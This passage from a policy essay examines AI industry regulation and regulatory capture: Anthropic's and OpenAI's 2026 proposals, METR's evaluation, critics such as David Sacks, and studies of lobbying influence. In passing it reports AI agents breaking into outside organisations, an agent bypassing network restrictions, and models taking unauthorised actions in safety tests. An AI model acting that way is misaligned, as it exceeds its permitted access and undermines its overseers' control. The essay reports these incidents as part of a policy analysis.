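METR's report on research inside Anthropic is an early test of the arrangement. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of this acceleration came from using AI in the research.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

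The refusal makes METR's independence more important, since Parliament has to trust its judgement about evidence that outsiders cannot see. The report gave critics of the industry a strong argument for new limits, which a captured evaluator might have avoided doing. But Anthropic broadly agreed with the conclusions, and Amodei was already warning about the speed of progress, so METR did not have to defy the company to publish them. METR's investigation of the Claude models that broke into outside organisations will be a harder test of its independence, because Anthropic has much more reason to dislike what METR might find.

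## When leading companies ask to be regulated: 2023 and 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices without being legally required to. Over the same months, both companies asked for national safety rules, and Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to stop a company from training a model. The industry's leaders had also asked for regulation in 2023, and enough time has passed to see what came of it.

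### Altman asks for licences

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also asked senators not to burden small companies and open-source projects.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published six days later, put that exemption in writing. Developers below "a significant capability threshold" would face no licences or audits. An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect systems above the threshold, restrict how companies used them and require audits. OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew each year. Amodei made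 milder recommendations to the Senate Judiciary Committee that year, including a "testing and auditing regime", according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

Critics doubted that an exemption for small developers would last. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that capable models would keep getting cheaper to train, so licensing would concentrate the market without stopping their spread. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would put too much power in the hands of a few companies.

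A licensing requirement is a stronger barrier than an audit or reporting requirement, because a company without a licence cannot operate, however much it is willing to spend. It comes close to control of entry, which Stigler listed among the things an industry might want from the state. Google and Meta could easily have afforded a licence, but newcomers were at risk. xAI, for example, started that same year and might have spent its first months waiting for permission.

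Altman's record gives the critics some support. When he called publicly for regulation, OpenAI had already asked EU officials to narrow the AI Act. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for American leadership. He may have changed his mind in the intervening two years, and DeepSeek's success had made Chinese competition look more urgent. But the new president also disliked regulation, and a company that stops supporting licensing once lighter rules become possible is probably responding at least partly to politics.

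### What became of the 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangers, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. Nine more companies had joined by the following summer. Several of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on sale.

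Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), giving credit only for what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well and published nothing, but outsiders cannot check this, so its promise does little to reassure them.

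President Biden made some of this a legal duty on 30 October 2023. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the Commerce Department any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The request for licences led to a set of promises and a reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months. Nobody needed permission to train a model, so the barrier that critics feared never existed. The episode is also a poor test of OpenAI's sincerity, because supporting a licensing law that Congress did not pass required very little of the company.

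### What the companies proposed in 2026

Amodei moved first, in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough and compared frontier models to aircraft, which need to pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, outsiders would test each model for its risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

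OpenAI followed on 9 September with an essay by Chris Lehane. He called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four pending California bills, according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* in the newsletter Malone News, which portrays the whole campaign as regulatory capture. A year earlier, Lehane had asked Governor Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by signing agreements elsewhere.

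The table shows how the main proposals changed over the year.

| Date in 2026 | Author | Main proposal | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic | Outside tests, with power to block or reverse a release | Federal government |
| 9 September | OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules | Federal government |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody; the accord is voluntary |
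| October | Anthropic's draft bill | Power to block a model that presents an imminent danger | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Power to block training as well as release; a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | A federal agency |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Limits on how capable models become relative to people | Shared industry standards |

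Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that even one company backing away from its voluntary promises would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The results of the 2023 commitments give him good reason to think so.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test it, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside every frontier company. The fourth principle is the waiting period. Under the fifth, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and would block the training or use of any model that crossed a threshold without them. Hot Air's *Anthropic's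 Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary that summarises the plan in detail, notes that the power to block models would not depend on an imminent danger.

The June essay's proposal would have let officials stop a model only at release. The November plan matters more for safety if the greatest danger comes from models that companies use internally, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face. It would also give officials far more power over a company's business.

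### The draft that Anthropic gave to Congress

Between those two essays, Anthropic circulated a much weaker bill on Capitol Hill, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The Commerce Department could have stopped a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face would have fallen far below that threshold. Evaluators would have registered with the department but not needed a licence, and the developer could have paid them. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

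Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Ball's licensing scheme for private auditors is meant to prevent this.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that lawmakers had asked what the company's June ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He defended the role of the courts as a safeguard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that officials never use that power. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement at length and concludes that the model-blocking clause "looks like choosing to prioritize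 their business interests".

The clause would have benefited Anthropic in particular by barring any other agency or official from suspending a model. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had halted Claude Fable 5 without going to court. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls, so the department might have kept the tool it used in June. The Fable order also shows that abuse of this power is a real possibility, so the clause had a public-interest justification too. That justification does not explain why the evaluators needed no licence, especially since Amodei had called in his June essay for private evaluators that the government would authorise and inspect.

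Yandle's bootleggers cared about details, and those in the October draft matter more than an essay because a legislator could have copied them into law. The November essay returned to a stronger position on blocking, licensing and state law. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may find it easier to be strict in an essay than in a bill.

### How much a 60- to 90-day wait would slow a company

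Amodei proposes the waiting period as a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. A newly trained model significantly more capable than earlier ones could not be used to help develop its successor for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could make the wait much longer. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

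Some critics treat this as a delay of two or three months in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company's researchers could carry on working during the wait with the previous model. What the company loses is roughly

days lost = w × a

where w is the length of the wait in days and a is how much faster research would go with the new model than with the old one. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, a 75-day wait costs the company 15 days of progress. If it would double the speed of research, the same wait costs 75 days. The rule therefore costs little while AI adds little to each round of research and becomes expensive when self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei wants it to take effect. (The 20 per cent is an invented figure.)

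Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. On the same assumption, that would cost it less than three days.

Who gains from the wait depends on how the law defines a significantly more capable model. If the agency compared each new model with the best existing model from any company, only the leading company would have to wait, and its competitors would catch up. If it compared each new model with the same company's previous one, every company would have to wait, and the companies' ranking would change much less. A leader trying to protect its position would prefer the second definition. Amodei also expects narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Companies would have an incentive to interpret them broadly, because better methods for making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

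### OpenAI's limits on capability

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, because even a system that shares human goals could be too far beyond human understanding for anyone to control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each threshold. The requirements at the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers perplexity, used alongside other tests, the most promising basis for the thresholds.

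Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual word at position i. (Real systems use fragments of words.) A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. At one in four, its perplexity would be 4, so a lower score is better.

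Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to calculate, but companies would have to agree on the test passage and keep it out of their training data. It also misses much of what makes a model dangerous. Later training can teach a model to plan an attack or use a computer without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more capable. Perplexity is especially awkward for comparing models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even small models of that period predicted the next token better than people did.

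Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says its details will matter a lot. It resembles the limit on yearly growth that OpenAI suggested in 2023, so the company did not invent the idea in response to its current competitors. OpenAI has also promised to publish its own perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, OpenAI wants shared standards so that companies exercising "greater caution" do not suffer a competitive disadvantage. This is the argument for a common rule expressed by the inequality b + g > c.

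### Would the rules reach small companies?

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has been making the opposite argument for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he compared federal testing to the offices that issue American driving licences, predicting that models would wait in line while China moved ahead.

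Sacks's most specific charge is that the October draft defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, when today's leading models use about 10^27 and even California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes his claim that a start-up fine-tuning an open-weight model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". In a post quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he wrote that audits and embedded evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that these costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses use.

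In his November essay, Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted to hold back smaller companies. He wrote that the regulation it supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

Anthropic's June framework supports his view. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The table applies that test to five invented companies.

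| Company | June framework | 10^25 with no financial test | SB 53's heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer: 10^27 operations, $65 billion revenue | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Laboratory with nothing to sell: 5 × 10^26 operations, $1.5 billion research budget | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| Start-up training its own model: 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million revenue | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
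| Start-up fine-tuning an open model of that size, $20 million revenue | Exempt | Covered if fine-tuning counts | Exempt |
| Software company fine-tuning the same model, $600 million AI revenue | Covered if fine-tuning counts | Covered if fine-tuning counts | Exempt |

The financial test exempts Sacks's start-up however low the compute threshold is. The framework also covers the rich laboratories without sales that SB 53 misses. Sacks is still partly right about established businesses, because the software company in the last row is not a frontier developer in any ordinary sense.

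Cimino described the October draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language. If the draft kept the financial test, Sacks's charge about start-ups is wrong. Otherwise, he is right about the bill and Amodei is right about the framework. Congress could easily fix both problems by writing the financial test into the law, raising the threshold to 10^26, and specifying how much fine-tuning makes a company responsible for someone else's model, as legislators tried to do in SB 1047.

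A narrow law would not satisfy every critic. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to rules aimed only at companies that can afford "armies of lawyers", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks those companies would write the rules and then use them to keep competitors out. Exempting start-ups does not address this objection, because an exempt company would face all the rules once it became a serious competitor.

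### The charge of a cartel

Sacks also accuses Amodei and Altman of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they can form a cartel. In a 13 September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their models were frightening enough. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic have a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission to slow down.

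Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law even if they mean well. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes Amodei's September essay as a request for an antitrust waiver. The sentence from the essay quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) is milder. In it, Amodei writes that for antitrust reasons it would help if the government were to "mediate or at least enable these discussions". Having officials in the room would make it harder for companies to secretly agree to raise prices, but it could not guarantee that they discussed only safety.

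The November plan depends much less on such talks. An agency would set the thresholds and decide which models to block, so the companies would not need to agree among themselves. They could lobby for the law together, which American courts generally allow even when the law would hurt a competitor. Sacks's objection now applies better to OpenAI's shared standards, since an industry committee that decides how capable everyone's models may become could also protect its members from a faster rival.

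His advice to slow down alone assumes that no competitor is close. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and says the latest ranks first on one index of coding agents. If Anthropic stopped for six months, Google would probably take some of its customers. Sacks is more convincing about motive. A company whose model enables a devastating cyberattack could face enormous claims for damages, and customers want predictable products, so some caution is profitable. These incentives make b, the private benefit of a safety measure in the inequality, larger than the companies suggest.

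Sacks has a financial interest too. Investors in start-ups gain from light regulation, just as Anthropic might gain from strict regulation, so neither man's finances are enough to decide who is right.

### What the delays cost

Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company is using the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He will extend the delay if progress is too slow. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

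The six-week delay could cost up to $750 million, based on the earlier estimate of up to $125 million a week for a developer with $65 billion in revenue. The real figure is probably much lower, because starting pretraining late does not necessarily delay the release by the same amount. Anthropic also kept selling new products, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. In late October, the company had told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the delay would last more than a month and was meant to protect the weights against theft. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this disclosure counts against the idea that Amodei invented the security reason for his essay. It also shows that he was repackaging a decision the company had already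 made.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost". In a separate security sprint, it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI has not published an estimate of what either step cost. The pauses are still better evidence of sincerity than a speech, because a company that wanted only good publicity could have got it without disrupting so much of its work.

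### Why the companies slowed down

No American law required any of these delays. SB 53 lets developers set their own conditions for training, and the EU's power over models that companies use internally is disputed. Fear of enforcement may have influenced OpenAI, which was facing questions from the EU and California by September.

Security incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses, which came soon after the incidents and stopped the kind of work involved in them. The engineering sprint followed the attack on Hugging Face. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the September pause to an agent that had bypassed network restrictions a few days earlier.

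The link is weaker for Anthropic. Amodei denies that an incident caused the training delay, and the prospectus mentioned theft of the weights rather than escaping agents. But the company also had good reason to worry about its models' behaviour. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI models in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

Pressure from employees probably contributed at both companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned on 8 September, accusing the industry of "gambling with our lives", and OpenAI and Anthropic published their calls for regulation within the next four days. VandeHei and Allen cite an Axios report of 24 November that many employees at both companies thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Amodei confirmed some of that report. The report cannot have caused the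 training delay, which Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier, but employees may already have been worried by then. Objections from OpenAI's staff also led Brockman to withdraw his second political donation.

The stock market listing is a poor explanation for the delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and a company about to sell shares would prefer to tell investors that its next product is ahead of schedule. The listing may have made a theft or a scandal more damaging, a reason to spend more on security. But it also puts pressure on Anthropic to keep releasing models, and the prospectus describes continuous releases as essential to staying at the frontier. Investors do not seem to have minded the November essay, as Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent that day, though they were recovering from a fall the week before.

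The prospect of new laws explains the essays much better than the delays. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 4 September, five days before OpenAI asked for national rules. A company facing a possible ban has good reason to offer Congress something milder. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that the Democrats' victories in November made safety legislation more likely, and Amodei published his most detailed plan less than four weeks later. He writes that he hopes Anthropic's experience can "demonstrate to lawmakers how safety-based pacing might work in practice". The 14-day wait looks partly like a pilot for a law he expects. But Amodei had asked for binding rules in June, before the ban bill and the elections, so politics can explain the timing of his later proposals better than it explains his basic position.

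### Telling sincere support from strategic support

Anthropic asks Congress for a wait of 60 to 90 days but imposes 14 days on itself. A sincere company might do the same, despite the appearance of hypocrisy, because it could lose customers if it alone waited longer. A better test of sincerity would be a public promise to wait 60 days once Google and OpenAI accept the same terms. A company that believed in the rule would have little reason to refuse, unless it feared an antitrust case.

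Consistency over time is also useful evidence. OhmyNews points out that Amodei published his November essay just as Google was catching up, but he had recommended compulsory testing in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company. He may still have been self-interested then, since a company that is behind can gain from slowing the leaders. Altman's support for licences in 2023 did not last. His new proposal will be more believable if OpenAI still supports binding limits when the White House opposes them, or when a limit would stop OpenAI's next model but not a competitor's.

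The history of meat inspection suggests asking who would pay for the regulation that companies request. Malone News reports that the large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 but successfully fought to make the Treasury pay for it. An AI company would be following their example if it asked for inspectors and then lobbied against a levy to fund them, or if it supported audits in public while asking to choose its own auditor. Amodei does better on the related question of liability, because he wants companies that obey the new rules to remain open to lawsuits.

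Anthropic's revised bill should be the most informative document. If the company means what Amodei wrote in his November essay, the bill will license evaluators, let an agency block training without proof of an imminent disaster, and leave states free to go further. It will also include the financial test from June and clearly exempt small companies that fine-tune open models. Omitting the stricter powers would suggest that the essay was mainly for the public, while a bill without the exemptions would support Sacks's argument.

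Sacks wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If Anthropic raised the threshold to 10^26, kept the financial test and exempted fine-tuning, and Sacks still called the bill regulatory capture, he would be objecting to regulating frontier companies at all.

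## What systematic studies of industry influence have found

Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 show how one company tried to change one bill. Researchers have also looked for patterns across many policy disputes by interviewing experts, coding news stories and counting the sources cited in comments to federal agencies. Most of this work records companies' attempts to influence policy, and it can rarely establish what the rules would have looked like without them.

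### Seventeen interviews with policy experts

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report on 17 interviews about industry influence in the US, held in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most.

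| Channel of influence | Example | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Telling officials that regulation would lose a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners with legislators | 13 |
| Influence through academia | Paying for research centres or lending computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
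| Influence through the media | Sponsored articles and events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | A promise of campaign money for like-minded candidates | 4 |

One expert mentioned flooding officials with information, and another slowing the work of standards bodies. Agenda-setting may have ranked first partly because the category is so broad, ranging from talk of China to a company's choice of safety tests. Donations would probably rank higher today, since the interviews took place a year and a half before Leading the Future began raising money.

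Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy. They worried mainly about corrosive capture, which leads to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The other thought AI companies did not yet have a successful business to protect, which is no longer true of the leading developers.

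The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only one, preventing harm, came up in more than half of the interviews. This makes Carpenter and Moss's test harder to apply, because people who disagree about a law's purpose will also disagree about whether a company has turned the law away from it.

### Changes of job and research money

Companies can also gain influence by hiring officials. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. This suggests the company had good access, but not that it got anything in return. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not consider such moves a major problem. Others expected more such moves once AI rules existed, because companies would especially value the people who had written the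 rules.

Industry money also pays for some technical advisers in government. One former congressional staffer said that offices with more technical expertise were less likely to support the most extreme regulation. This may be because the advisers are protecting their funders, or because people who understand a technology write more moderate rules.

Universities depend on companies for money and for the computing power needed for research on large models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. They also criticise a 2024 article that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research and founders of several AI companies, had business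 ties that the article did not disclose. A note was later added saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

Such ties do not determine what a researcher will conclude. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a member of the expert group whose report to Governor Newsom drew the parallel with tobacco companies, which an AI company would be unlikely to choose. But a company can fund researchers who already agree with it, so that their views reach more officials without the company having to change anyone's mind. Each of those researchers can honestly say that the money made no difference to their work.

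### A hundred news stories

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted industry influence into 27 patterns, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. They found 249 instances of these patterns in 100 news stories.

The study used 25 stories chosen at random from 100 that researchers had shared in a private discussion group, and 75 Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. These periods were around the EU's final negotiations over the AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To select the Reuters stories, the team started with about 24,600 search results, kept Reuters articles whose headlines contained words such as "OpenAI", "Musk" or "antitrust", removed irrelevant ones by hand and drew a sample from each period.

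The most common patterns involved shaping public debate, followed by breaking existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreting them in contentious ways. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 stories, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

The results depended heavily on the choice of stories. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles that researchers had shared, but in only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. Advocacy had come up in 13 of the 17 expert interviews, so news coverage probably misses much of what happens in private meetings. It is better at recording public arguments and lawsuits. The search may also have favoured stories about alleged lawbreaking, since "antitrust" was one of the headline search terms.

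Two people coded each story separately and often disagreed about what counted as an instance. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 stories, some of the same patterns for 44 and none of the same patterns for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. The final figures therefore depend heavily on the judgement of a small team, and another team might have reached a very different total.

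Many of the 249 instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A company that trains a model on pirated books, for example, may be breaking the law without having changed it. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. They also accept, in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, that they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between companies' attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The average number of patterns per story rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025, possibly because companies became more aggressive or because reporters became more interested in the subject.

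### Whose evidence reached federal agencies

Dickinson cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 article *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, which argues that AI is prone to capture because innovation is rapid, companies have better information, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. If companies' power comes from what they know, one might expect their written advice to officials to contain more technical evidence than anyone else's.

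Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found the opposite. They studied comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 US federal agencies. Anyone may submit such comments, and an agency writing a binding rule must consider them. The team obtained 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, very short comments and unreadable files. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited and checked the results against 101 hand-annotated documents.

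The table gives the number of citations the study's statistical model predicts for a comment of typical length. The last column compares how often each group cited research articles.

| Commenter | Expected citations | Research articles cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | No clear difference |
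| Government body | 8.6 | About 6 times |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | About 3 times |
| University | 9.6 | About 8 times |

Businesses relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. This suggests that businesses describe their experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work. Of these self-citations, 55 per cent came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Preprints, which have not yet passed peer review, made up 64 per cent of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38 per cent for universities. The figure for businesses comes from only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further research.

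This is good evidence that companies do not dominate the published research cited in public comments. It is much weaker evidence about their influence, because officials may learn more from a company's unpublished test results than from ten citations, and companies can also present those results in private meetings. The study did not test whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the proposals had not yet led to one.

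The data also don't fully support the study's label of "honest broker" for civil society groups, which is based on the many kinds of source they cite. An honest broker helps officials see a wider range of options, but the team did not record which options each comment supported. A campaign group can cite 20 varied sources in favour of a single policy.

### Safety research as an argument against rules

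Companies can also use safety work to influence the law. Drawing on the legal scholar Tim Wu, Yew and Judge (2025) distinguish in *Anti-Regulatory AI* between using a technique to avoid an existing rule and using it to persuade legislators to write a different one.

Their best example of avoidance is a 2018 agreement between Google and Mastercard. The companies used encryption to match people's online activity with purchases in shops, without either seeing the other's raw data. This gave customers some protection. It also allowed Google to argue that it was not handling identifying information, and so to stay outside some privacy rules.

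Safety testing can serve the second purpose. In 2023 OpenAI told US officials that methods of evaluating AI risks were still "nascent" and that government should help develop them. Anthropic used the same word in its response to SB 1047 to argue against making detailed rules too early. Yew and Judge argue that companies' voluntary frameworks can then replace binding law, though they do not claim that the safety techniques are useless. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, makes the related complaint that talk of safety can make harmful products look respectable.

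California's experience only partly supports this argument. Voluntary frameworks did not prevent SB 53, though they did influence its form.

### How much evidence should come first

Newsom rejected SB 1047 partly because he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that a very high standard of evidence can prevent officials from getting the evidence they need, because companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong.

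Past success can also make people less willing to listen to warnings, as it did with engineers on the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues place a warning against hasty action from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965 beside one from members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which.

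The striking resemblance doesn't prove that the recent warning is wrong, because people with good reasons for caution use the same words as people who are stalling. Casper and colleagues accept that supporters of evidence-based policy are a varied group, and the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2024 article with the undisclosed ties called for strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, and favoured incident reporting and testing. Casper and colleagues also want governments to begin with rules that produce information.

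Both positions are therefore compatible with a disclosure law like SB 53, but they differ over rules that could stop a company from training or releasing a model. People who ask for more evidence can be judged partly by whether they support the reporting duties that would supply it. A company that opposes a strict rule because nobody has proved the danger, and also opposes mandatory reporting of near misses, is probably trying to delay regulation.

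### Why regulators still need the companies

Wei and colleagues say that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because companies have technical knowledge that officials lack. The history of SB 1047 supports this view, since legislators fixed the bill's requirement for a pre-training safety judgement only in response to a business group's complaint. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

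Officials would still face pressure from other interest groups if AI companies were excluded. Ball points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. These groups would have their own reasons to influence an AI regulator, and without the developers there might be nobody to correct their technical claims.

Useful advice from companies usually comes with self-interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. The staffer also said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know far more than anyone else in the discussion.

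This is a good reason to listen to companies, but a weak reason to do so in private. A developer can explain in a public letter why a test is impossible, and a rival or an academic can then check the claim. Secrecy is easier to justify when the explanation would reveal a security weakness or a valuable training method. None of these studies compares rules written with companies' help to rules written without it, so the claim that excluding companies produces worse law rests on individual examples.

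### Proposed safeguards

Most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that disclosing meetings and gifts would be enough. One had attended dinners that stretched the limits on gifts as far as they would go. The study's main recommendations would instead make officials and researchers less dependent on the industry:

- Government should hire more technical staff and improve their pay and working conditions.
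- Universities and auditors need funding from outside the industry, and academics need their own access to data and computing power.
- Civil society groups should be able to comment before officials write the first draft, when the basic approach is still open.
- Ethics offices should enforce stricter limits on the jobs that officials can take after leaving government, and learn enough about AI companies to recognise a conflict of interest.

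The last proposal may deter engineers from taking government jobs, because it would keep them out of the industry afterwards. Many of the experts also thought there was no practical remedy for officials' admiration of successful technology executives.

Birhane and colleagues go further, calling for a separation between public and private interests and for binding rules on how officials deal with companies. They draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The comparison with tobacco is limited because doctors could use their patients' records to establish that smoking causes cancer, without help from cigarette manufacturers, whereas nobody outside a developer can examine an unreleased model unless the developer allows it. Strict separation would therefore work better if officials already had their own testing laboratories and a legal right to inspect models.

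### How to measure influence

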